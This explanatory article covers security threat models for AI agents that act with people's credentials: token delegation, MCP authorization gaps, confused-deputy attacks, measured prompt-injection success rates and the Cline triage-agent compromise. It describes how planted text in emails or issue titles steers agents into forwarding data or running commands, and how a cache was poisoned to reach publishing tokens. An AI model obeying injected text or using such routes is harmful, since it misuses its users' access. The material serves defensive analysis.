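# Security threat models for AI agents that act with human users' credentials

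## What does a threat model assume about a person who holds credentials?

A threat model is a written account of what an organization wants to protect, who or what could harm it and how, and what the organization trusts. Security teams write one before choosing defences, because they can't judge a defence without some idea of who will try to get past it. Commonly used threat models cover two kinds of actor, people and programs that follow fixed instructions. AI agents are a more recent kind. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it chooses and carries out actions. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, writes that organizations increasingly use agents for work ranging from looking up information to software development and security operations. An agent that acts with access a company gave to a human employee also inherits defences designed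 for humans.

### The parts of a threat model

A small insurance firm's critical assets are those whose loss would seriously harm it, such as customer records, the payment system and the source code of its website. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), a handbook from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has firms ask who has access to each critical asset, what kind of access they have, how the firm grants and revokes it, and how often anyone audits it. The firm then works out how each of those people could use their access and knowledge to do damage.

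*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose vocabulary the field still uses, describes three basic forms of damage to information: someone reads what they should not, changes what they should not, or prevents legitimate users from working.

The adversaries are whoever might do this: a criminal gang, a competitor, a clerk with debts. For each, the model records capabilities, meaning what that adversary can do. One capability is speed, which the 1975 tutorial illustrates with four-letter passwords. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, of them. An attacker who types one guess at a terminal every five seconds would need about 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all. A computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second. Whether the password protects anything therefore depends on what the model assumes about the attacker.

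A trust boundary is a line that a request may cross only after a check. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a door in it and a guard at the door who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. Designers must decide where to build the walls and how much to trust whoever has come through. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication was that the "intruder" may be a legitimate user of the system. A threat model can cover only the threats its writers thought of, but they warned that a proof of security would have to anticipate every possible threat, because security is a negative goal (nobody should ever get unauthorized use).

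### Credentials and rights

The visitor shows the guard a credential, which is anything that proves the right to act, such as a password, a key or a token. The check has two stages that people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization determines what that party may do. In the 1975 tutorial's example, an airline's booking system authenticates both a reservation agent and a boarding agent when they log in. It authorizes only the boarding agent to print the full passenger list for a flight, because the airline wants a manager to see any police request for that list.

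A principal is a person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant rights to. Saltzer and Schroeder also call the principal the "unit of accountability", meaning that it is held responsible if something goes wrong.

A token is a digital credential issued for certain uses, often with an expiry time, and its scope is the set of operations it permits. A calendar program might hold a token whose scope covers reading appointments but not deleting them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) explains how OAuth, a widely used standard, specifies the way systems generate, protect and deliver such tokens. The idea is much older than OAuth. The 1975 glossary defines a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that counts as proof of authorization for whoever presents it, which makes it convenient to use but also a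 target for theft.

Least privilege is the rule that a principal gets only the rights its task needs. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer published five design principles in 1974, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user computer system. A 1975 tutorial lists eight, including least privilege, and gives two reasons for the rule: it limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after a misuse.

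Half a century later, the rule is official policy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of safeguards, or "controls", that American federal agencies and many firms use. The catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, applies least privilege to users and also to "processes acting on behalf of users". One refinement bars software chosen by the organization from running with more rights than the person who runs it. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, the version for cloud services that sell to the US government, extends this limit to all software except what the provider has explicitly documented. The FedRAMP version draws on a release of the catalogue last modified in May 2026, so the rules are current.

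### People and fixed programs

NIST names ten types of account, including individual, shared, guest, emergency and service accounts. These accounts have only two kinds of holder.

One is the fixed program, which uses a service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. The insurance firm might have one for its nightly database backup. The older model assumes that such a program will behave the same way each time it runs. An engineer can read its code in advance, it has no motives, and a plausible email will not persuade it to do something else. It can still contain a bug, and an attacker can tamper with it or steal its key. So the defences are to inspect the code, give the account narrow rights and guard the key.

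A firm cannot inspect a person who holds credentials the way it can inspect a program's code. Employees choose their own steps, and the firm wants them to, because it hires them for their judgement. It therefore relies on background checks, training, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Programs that an employee starts, such as a spreadsheet or a mail client, run under that employee's account, and the threat model treats their actions as the employee's own.

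An AI agent does not fit neatly into either kind. Booth and colleagues describe agents as systems that can make decisions autonomously and act with limited human supervision. Their paper is more a request for comment than a standard. Among other things, they ask how access systems can tell agent identities from human ones, and how anyone can set least privilege for an agent when the actions it will need to take are hard to predict at deployment. Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, says it received over 600 formal responses.

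### The insider

Insider threat research has studied people with valid credentials more closely than any other area of security has. Gardner and colleagues define insider threat as the potential for someone with current or past authorized access to harm the organization, whether maliciously or unintentionally. An insider doesn't need to break in, because the organization's access controls let them through.

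The evidence comes mostly from court cases. According to the Software Engineering Institute, the first edition of the handbook was based on 150 incidents in critical American industries between 1996 and 2002, which its CERT group studied with the US Secret Service. The collection has since grown to more than 3,000 incidents. Security writers usually sort the motives into greed, grievance, coercion and carelessness, but some incidents fit these categories better than others.

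Greed motivates much of the fraud and theft of trade secrets. Gardner and colleagues count 53 incidents with a financial conflict of interest and 33 in which the insider had money trouble. Grievance appears around departures, as in the classic case of a resentful administrator who deletes a database on the way out. Termination is the most common stressor in the collection, at 375 incidents, followed by resignation at 245, and 57 insiders were visibly disgruntled.

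Coercion is harder to find in the counts, but NIST has a control that addresses it. The control has organizations disable the accounts of high-risk individuals, including people who intend harm and people "through whom adversaries will cause harm", which covers both the blackmailed and the duped. The handbook's current definition of insider threat explicitly includes carelessness, such as an employee sending the customer list to the wrong address.

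The collection includes only incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, so it describes insiders whom organizations caught and pursued. It probably undercounts careless insiders and those whose firms quietly let them go. The counts of stressors also lack a comparison group, and many people resign without taking anything. The Software Engineering Institute wrote that the twelve practices in its first edition would have been effective at preventing or detecting the malicious activity in the 150 original cases, but that is a judgement in hindsight, not the result of a trial. Still, the collection is hard to improve on as a picture of what defenders expect from a person with access.

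Separation of duties, a defence that appears throughout this literature, means splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. At the insurance firm, the clerk who enters a new supplier's bank details cannot also approve payments to that supplier. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) lists it second among its practices, in the same item as least privilege. NIST adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit of that access. For the most dangerous commands, its catalogue has a stricter version called dual authorization, in which two authorized people must approve a command before it runs, much as some bank safe-deposit boxes need two keys to open.

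Requiring two employees to approve a payment makes a fraudulent one less likely to go through, provided they decide independently. If one employee in a hundred would approve a fraudulent payment, the chance that both would do so is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten thousand. If the two are friends who have agreed on a plan, the chance rises back towards one in a hundred, so NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff.

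### Six assumptions

Six assumptions about people can be inferred from the controls in these texts by asking what must be true of people for each control to work. None of the texts contains a list of such assumptions.

1. A person acts in few places at once. Session limits rest on this. NIST has organizations cap the number of simultaneous sessions on an account, and each organization fills in the number. Someone at a desk in Leeds needs one session, perhaps three, and a further one from another continent suggests that somebody else has the password. Not everyone applies the cap everywhere: the U.S. Department of Education (2025), in its access control standard, lists it for high-impact systems only.

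2. A person works at human pace. People read before they click, and they go home at night. Anomaly detection, meaning software that learns an account's normal pattern and raises an alert when activity departs from it, makes use of that regularity. NIST gives unusual hours and unusual locations as its examples, and Gardner and colleagues recommend a baseline of normal behaviour for the workforce as well as for the network. The ways in which insiders took data out also have a human scale. Email leads with 141 incidents, but paper accounts for 80 and word of mouth for 42.

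3. A person can usually tell an instruction from information. A clerk who opens an invoice reading "pay this account today" understands that a supplier is asking and that her manager has not ordered anything. Fraudsters work on exactly this ability, and sometimes they win. Security training assumes that the ability exists and that practice sharpens it. Training stood first among the practices of Cappelli and colleagues in 2005, and it is still in the handbook's 2021 edition.

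4. A person fears sanction. Discipline works only on someone with a job, a reputation or their liberty to lose. NIST requires a notice at logon that unauthorized use is subject to criminal and civil penalties, and specifies it only for logons by human users. Gardner and colleagues ask for consistent enforcement of workplace rules, though they do not lean on fear alone. They also recommend positive incentives, and report that insider misbehaviour is lower where employees feel that the organization supports them.

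5. A person leaves a log entry that identifies who decided. Audit depends on a short chain of inference: the log names an account, the account belongs to one person, and that person chose to do what the log records. NIST warns about shared accounts because they break the middle link. With the chain intact, investigators can reconstruct events and attribute a violation to someone who can answer for it.

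6. Others can stop a person before much happens. The exposure window is the time from the first harmful action to the moment the credential stops working, and how much it matters depends on how much the holder can do per hour. Periodic access review, in which managers check whether each employee still needs each right, is comfortable with long windows. A firm that reviews every quarter accepts that a needless right may stay live for three months. For urgent cases NIST has organizations disable a high-risk individual's account within a period that they set themselves. Cutting someone off has a price too, as Saltzer and Schroeder noticed: withdrawing access in the middle of a task may badly disrupt the user, while letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive.

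| No. | Assumption about the person | Control that rests on it | Where the control appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acts in few places at once | Session limits | NIST |
| 2 | Works at human pace | Anomaly detection | NIST; Gardner and colleagues |
| 3 | Can usually tell an instruction from information | Security training | Cappelli and colleagues; Gardner and colleagues |
| 4 | Fears sanction | Discipline and warning notices | NIST; Gardner and colleagues |
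| 5 | Leaves a log entry that identifies who decided | Audit | Cappelli and colleagues; NIST |
| 6 | Gives others time to step in before much happens | Periodic access review | NIST |

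## How does an agent come to act with a person's authority?

All six assumptions concern whoever holds the credential, so a firm that adopts agents must first work out how an agent gets one. Suppose Priya, a claims handler at the insurance firm, wants an agent to find every water-damage claim that still lacks a repair estimate and remind the contractors. She can let the agent work inside her own login session, store a long-lived key for it, or grant it a limited token. Her choice affects what the agent can reach, whose name appears in the logs, and how the firm can revoke the access.

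### Working inside the person's session

Priya installs the agent on her laptop and starts it like any other program. The operating system runs it under her account, so it can open every file she can open, including files that have nothing to do with claims. It can usually also read the keys that other programs keep in her home folder, and often the cookies in her browser. A login cookie is a small piece of data that lets a website recognize her requests without asking for her password again.

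*Security Best Practices*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, shows how an attacker could use this access. In its example, a single start-up command installs a malicious component and then uploads the user's private login key to another website. The guide recommends running such tools in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few permissions, which someone has to set up.

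Other agents operate the browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, gives OpenAI's Operator as an example. Services often limit what programs may do through controls in the API, the interface they offer to programs. An agent that uses the web page instead bypasses those controls.

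When an agent opens a file with Priya's credentials, the claims system logs that Priya opened it. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's own. Under one proposal, Web Bot Auth, agent platforms would cryptographically sign their web requests so that websites could recognize traffic from a known company's agents. The signature would show which platform sent the request, but not what Priya had allowed the agent to do.

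The firm cannot revoke the agent's access separately from Priya's. Priya can quit the program, but if the agent, or something it installed, has already copied a cookie or a key, the firm must also end her sessions and replace her keys, and she loses access while that happens.

### Storing a long-lived key

Priya could instead create an API key, a long string of characters that a service accepts from any program that presents it. She makes one on the claims system's settings page and pastes it into the agent's configuration. The agent can now reach whatever the service allows with that key. On some services that means her whole account, while others let her pick a subset. The key doesn't give the agent her files or her other logins, but it keeps working when she is asleep or on holiday.

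A service that logs each key separately can distinguish the agent's requests from Priya's, provided that nothing else uses the same key. But many firms don't keep keys separate. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide. When five agents share a key, the log shows which key was used but not which agent made the request.

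Priya withdraws access by deleting the key. This is simple if only one agent uses it, but if a reporting script and two colleagues' spreadsheets depend on the same key, they stop working too, so everyone has a reason to keep it. A key with no expiry date may stay live until somebody remembers to delete it.

### Granting a limited token

OAuth lets Priya give the agent some of her rights without giving it her password. The agent opens a page in her browser from the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. She logs in there, sees which rights the agent is requesting, and approves them. The server sends the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. In the version agents commonly use, the agent must also present a secret it generated at the start, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.

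The agent can reach only what the token's scope permits. A token can also carry an identifier for the program that requested it, so a service could log a call as "Priya, through the claims agent". But South reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it.

The program's identifier may also be unreliable. Dynamic client registration lets any program sign itself up and receive an identifier, with no link to a real developer or company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) relied on this method but now discourages it, according to its *Key Changes* (2026). In the replacement, the developer publishes a description of the program at a web address. That proves who controls the address, but the protocol's security guide notes that a malicious program on the user's own machine can still use a legitimate program's name.

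Priya can withdraw the grant at the authorization server without losing her own access. The withdrawal may not take effect at once, because a service that checks tokens without contacting the issuer will accept a token until it expires. Short expiry times reduce this delay. However, many agents also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens while Priya is away. Even if each access token lasts only five minutes, the agent can obtain hundreds in a row unless she revokes the grant.

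### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that works in Priya's session impersonates her. It acts with her credential, so the receiving system identifies only Priya. The alternative is delegation, in which the credential names both the person and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard RFC 8693, defines both terms. When A impersonates B, "A is B within the context of the rights authorized by the token". Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is representing B.

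Delegation and impersonation differ in whom the token names, not in how much power it gives. Jones and colleagues point out that an impersonation token can have a narrow scope, a short life or a single permitted use. A delegation token can carry every right Priya has, and an agent that deletes the claims database with such a token does as much damage as one that impersonates her. But delegation lets the firm find out which agent did it and write rules for that agent that don't apply to Priya. South wants delegation to replace impersonation for these reasons, but notes a privacy risk, since records good enough for an audit can also be used to track what a person does across many services.

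Token exchange is one way to get a delegation token. Priya's agent sends the authorization server two tokens, one that represents Priya and one that represents the agent. It also indicates which service it wants to use and with what scope. The server checks both tokens. Priya's may contain a field naming the parties allowed to act for her, and the server can use this field to decide whether the claims agent is among them. It then issues a new token, usually signed so that the agent cannot alter it. The contents might look like this:

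```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.insurer.example",
  "sub": "priya@insurer.example",
  "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" },
  "aud": "https://claims.insurer.example",
  "scope": "claims:read documents:read reminders:send",
  "exp": 1791369000
}
```

The first line identifies the server that issued the token. The other fields matter more here.

| Field | Meaning | Value for Priya's task |
|---|---|---|
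| `sub` (subject) | The person whose rights the agent is using | Priya |
| `act` (actor) | The party that is using them | The claims agent |
| `aud` (audience) | The intended recipient; any other service should reject the token | The claims system |
| `scope` | The operations that the token permits | Read claims, read attached documents, send reminders |
| `exp` (expiry) | The time after which the token is invalid, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 10:30 UTC on 7 October 2026 |

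The agent's own token is an optional part of the request. If the agent sends only Priya's token, delegation is impossible under the standard, and a successful exchange returns a token without the `act` field. A developer who leaves out the agent's token therefore gets impersonation, and the agent works just as well.

### What the token leaves out

None of these fields records whether Priya wanted a particular action. She asked about water-damage claims, but if the agent opens her neighbour's medical claim, it presents the same valid token, so the claims system has no basis for rejecting the request. Likewise, `reminders:send` allows the agent to remind a contractor whose estimate is late or one who sent his last week.

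WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes an agent that asks to delete a production database. The request succeeds because the agent's token is valid, meant for that service, and includes the necessary right, which the user granted three hours earlier. WorkOS has a commercial interest in the problem and supported South's work on the OpenID paper, but the example follows from how scopes work.

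Finer scopes would reduce the gap. The firm could issue a token for claim 4417 alone, but only if it knew in advance that the agent would need that claim. Booth and colleagues raised this difficulty about least privilege. South traces part of the problem to the way people instruct agents. A click on a "send" button is a clear instruction that a system can log, but when someone forwards an email thread with "please sort this out" on top, the agent has to work out what the person wants and which rights it needs.

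Some designers have tried to record what the user wants. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign one statement of what they want to buy and another for the specific purchase. This gives a shop much better evidence of the user's wishes than a scope does. But for tasks the user authorized in advance, the agent may produce the second statement itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the first, so the quality of the evidence depends on those conditions.

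### One task, one agent and two sub-agents

South says OAuth works well when an agent uses several tools inside one organization and the user is present. Otsuka and colleagues likewise say it handles a single step of delegation well. Problems arise when the agent delegates part of the task further.

Suppose the claims agent starts a search sub-agent to list the claims without an estimate. Some contractors posted their estimates as letters, which the firm scanned, so the search sub-agent asks a document reader to check the scans. Each program needs less authority than the one before. The document reader in particular should not be able to send anything, because it also handles text written by strangers.

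| Who holds the token | Scope it should have | Names in the `act` field, current actor first |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | Read claims, read documents, send reminders | Claims agent |
| Search sub-agent | Read claims, read documents | Search sub-agent, claims agent |
| Document reader | Read documents | Document reader, search sub-agent, claims agent |

Priya remains the subject throughout. At each handover, the party passing on the work should exchange its token for a narrower one, a practice called scope attenuation. Jones and colleagues let a program request a narrower scope, but leave what is issued to each authorization server's policy. Checking that the new scope is narrower can also be hard because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If the document reader belongs to an outside firm that calls its rights `archive.view`, the claims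 system can't automatically confirm that this is narrower than `documents:read`.

The exchanges also take time because each one needs a round trip to the authorization server. Token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits avoid the round trip by letting the holder make a more restricted copy of a token without contacting the issuer. But according to South, nobody has a clear way to cancel all the copies at once.

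The record of who asked and who acted can be lost at several points. If the search sub-agent passes on the token it received, the log attributes the document reader's work to someone else, and the document reader gets rights it doesn't need. If a token exchange leaves out the actor's token, the log names only Priya. If a sub-agent calls the claims system through its own service account, the log shows the program but not that it acted for Priya. Information may also be lost when one type of token is replaced by another. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent the acting party across token types. His proposed fix is an individual draft that no standards body has adopted.

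Even a complete chain has limited use when a service decides whether to allow a request. Under RFC 8693, the service must base that decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as information only. The claims system may therefore trust the document reader and allow its request, even though an agent that the claims system distrusts passed the job along. Investigators can read the full history afterwards.

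Access gets harder to withdraw each time it is passed on. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another doesn't tightly link the two, and that revoking the old one doesn't automatically revoke the new one. If Priya cancels the claims agent's access at 10:20, the document reader might keep working until its token expires. For an agent that makes many requests a minute, South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, because a time limit alone does little to contain the damage.

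### Does the Model Context Protocol check each tool?

Agents often reach a system like the firm's through MCP. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, such as "search claims" or "send reminder", and the model chooses which to call. An MCP client in the agent's software passes the calls to the server. South describes MCP as the most widely adopted protocol of its kind and notes that its initial design had no authentication.

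Otsuka and colleagues write that once an agent has authenticated to an MCP server, it can use every tool on that server, with no credential check for each tool. Priya's agent might connect to search claims and also be able to delete them. The paper reviews about 80 sources and takes this point from earlier writing about threats to agents, not from tests of running servers.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dates from 28 July, three months after their paper, and makes authorization optional. When a web-based server uses it, every request must carry a token, and the server must verify that the token was issued for it. The token's recipient field therefore identifies a server, not a tool.

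Servers can use scopes to control access to individual tools. When a token lacks the scope for an operation, the server should refuse the request and tell the client which scopes it needs, which the server may determine from the details of the request. A server that requires `claims:read` for searching and a separate `claims:delete` for deleting checks each call. But the specification doesn't require every tool to have its own scope, and a server with one scope for everything complies. The report is therefore right about what the protocol guarantees, but too strong if readers take it to mean that servers cannot check individual tools. Finding out how many servers do so would require a survey.

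The July revision did not change this. Its list of changes includes stricter checks on which authorization server issued a response, but no rule on credentials for individual tools. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the authorization changes as clarifications of established practice rather than new concepts.

One of those clarifications conflicts with the need to narrow rights along a chain of agents. When a client requests a new right, it should also request its earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. If the server gives no guidance at the start, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. By late afternoon, Priya's agent might hold a token with every right it has needed that day. The protocol's security guide tells developers to start with a minimal set of scopes and lists catch-all scopes as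 a common mistake, partly because they hide what the user meant each operation to do.

The report applies best when the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server runs on Priya's own laptop and exchanges text directly with the agent's software. Under the MCP specification, such servers should not use its OAuth process and should instead take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings and keys already on the machine. The agent is then working within Priya's session again, and whoever wrote the server decides what checks, if any, apply to individual tools.

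MCP's authorization rules also do not extend beyond the MCP server. If the "send reminder" tool works through an outside email service, the MCP server needs a separate credential for that service, because the specification forbids forwarding the token it received from the agent. South found that developers often implement this step in their own way. If a server uses one key for all its users, the email service's log identifies neither Priya nor her agent. The July revision documents a convention for attaching a shared trace identifier to requests. Investigators could use the identifier to match a line in the email service's log to one in the MCP server's log if both systems kept it, but it does not prove that Priya asked for anything.

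## How can an outsider use an agent's credentials without stealing them?

An outsider can misuse Priya's access without her password or her agent's token if he can get the agent to act for him. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that another party induces to misuse its legitimate rights. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

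### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory.

One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

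Hardy finds problems with the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing to its own directory could block legitimate writes there. Barring it from the billing file by name would mean an engineer had to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. He concludes that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but soon found that some programs needed to choose among more than two sources.

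His preferred remedy was the capability, the unforgeable ticket in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

### An agent with an inbox

Suppose Priya lets an agent read her email and send replies. A stranger sends her an email containing text that gets the agent to forward this week's claims list to an outside address.

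| Role | At Tymshare | In Priya's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Program with legitimate rights | The compiler | The mail agent |
| Party who lacks those rights | The customer | The stranger |
| What that party supplies | A file name | Text in an email |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write in the directory | Whether the agent's token permits sending |
| Result | Tymshare loses its billing records | The claims list leaves the firm |

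The stranger's attack is easier to prepare than that of Hardy's customer, who had to discover a particular file name and enter it where the compiler accepted one. The stranger can write ordinary English anywhere in his message. But his attack is less reliable, because the compiler did the same thing every time, while an agent may ignore a hundred such messages before it follows one.

The University of Texas lecture *The Confused Deputy*, which shares its title with Hardy's paper, points out that the access check succeeds in Hardy's case. It also succeeds in Priya's, because the agent's token is valid and its scope covers sending. A second login factor doesn't help, because Priya completed the login herself. Short expiry times and key rotation limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but nobody has stolen this one. An alarm for logins from unfamiliar machines doesn't go off, because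 the request comes from the agent's usual machine.

A delegation token would put the agent's name in the log beside Priya's, but the stranger's name would still be missing. The firm might notice the action itself, such as a large attachment going to a new address. To do that, it has to judge what the agent is doing, because a check of the agent's identity would find nothing wrong.

### Instructions and data in one text

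An outsider can use an agent's credentials through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it and follow it as an instruction. Researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives in an email, web page or file that the user didn't write.

The attack works because the agent's software gives the language model one long text that combines the developer's rules, Priya's request and the emails it has fetched. The software marks where each part begins, and developers train the model to give some parts priority over others, but this priority is a learned tendency that nothing in the model guarantees. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 article from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, traces the problem to this mixing of trusted instructions with outside data.

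A well-written database program sends the command and the customer's name separately, so the name can't become a command whatever it contains. With a language model, developers can only make it rarer for data to be treated as a command, unless they limit what the rest of the system lets the model do. Security training assumes that a clerk can usually tell an instruction from information, but an agent's ability to do so has to be measured.

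### How often do the attacks succeed?

The CAISI test of January 2025 is dated, but it shows why the choice of attacks matters. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent comes across planted text. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest known attack succeeded against it 11% of the time. Red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

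*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later and much larger test, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, an agent did an ordinary task and the attacker could put text in one place. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and didn't reveal it in its reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

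It is hard to estimate the risk to Priya's inbox from these percentages. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a stranger usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message. But the rates are successes divided by all attempts, including those by beginners and drafts that nobody submitted for judging, so a skilled attacker should do better than average. Even against Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate, participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

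Newer models do better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes pre-release testing, gives results for three kinds of work. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
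| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03%; 23 scenarios | 0.56%; 13 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14%; 7 scenarios | 0.54%; 1 scenario | 0.25%; 1 scenario |
| Browsing: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5%; 81 scenarios | 3.70%; 11 scenarios | 0%; 0 scenarios |

The safeguards in all three tests include probes that check incoming material for likely injections. The browsing test also uses a classifier, a second model that blocks actions that look dangerous.

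Anthropic benefits if these numbers look good, though it also published some unflattering ones. The coding result deserves particular caution because the attacker, an automated tool from Gray Swan, had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models. The test therefore doesn't show how Opus 5 would fare against an attacker that had practised on Opus 5.

The company also tested its own and other firms' models on 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the first competition, Gray Swan's organizers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with this style of attack.

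### What repetition does to a small chance

If an attack has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent (the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next), a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. That leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The formula for a chance p and n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success if each has a 1% chance, and about 350 if each has a 0.2% chance.

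An attacker can make 350 attempts by email with little effort, and these attempts are harder to detect than password guesses. A wrong password leaves a failed login in the records, and many systems lock the account after a few failures. When an agent reads a malicious email and ignores it, the log may record only that it read an email.

Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how far off the formula's predictions can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's results against strong attacks in another Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. That model was released in February 2026 and has since been overtaken. The table compares these and other measurements with the formula's predictions.

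| Model and source | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

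The measured figures are lower because they average across scenarios with different success rates. In the test of Opus 5 operating a computer, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, and all of them came from one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. All 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same independent 0.54% chance, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. A firm can't tell from the 0.54% average whether its own setup resembles the one vulnerable scenario or the other 13.

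Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees how an agent responds can improve the next message, which raises the chance that it succeeds. And if many agents run on the same model, they will tend to fail on the same attacks. Anthropic notes that a single malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

### The Cline compromise

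Cline is an open-source coding assistant with over five million installations by its own count. Its code is on GitHub, where anyone can report a bug by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent, running on Claude, to read and respond to new issues.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could read the code and write to issues, but it had no permission to change the code or publish a release. It also had access to a shell, a tool that runs whatever commands it receives. A stranger could therefore run their own program on the agent's machine by writing an issue title that steered the agent.

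That machine held no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An intruder could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then leave altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would load them and run the intruder's code with access to the publishing tokens. The intruder could use those tokens to publish ordinary releases as well as nightly ones.

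Security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found this route and reported it privately to Cline on 1 January 2026. He followed up several times without getting a substantive answer, then published it in *Clinejection* on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the public package registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team thought it had finished. The next day Khan heard from an anonymous correspondent who said he had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

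On 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' machines. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs judged the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

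Rizwan puts the exposure window at those eight hours, but it is longer if counted from the first harmful action. Khan found failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that looked like someone tampering with the cache. If that person took the token then, it remained usable for at least two weeks.

Nobody has shown publicly that the intruder got in through the agent. Khan calls it the most obvious path but says the first step is unclear, and The Hacker News could not establish who was responsible. One commentary, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, says the attacker found and reused Khan's demonstration before Khan published it. The evidence for the weakness itself is stronger, because Khan reproduced the first step on a copy of the project.

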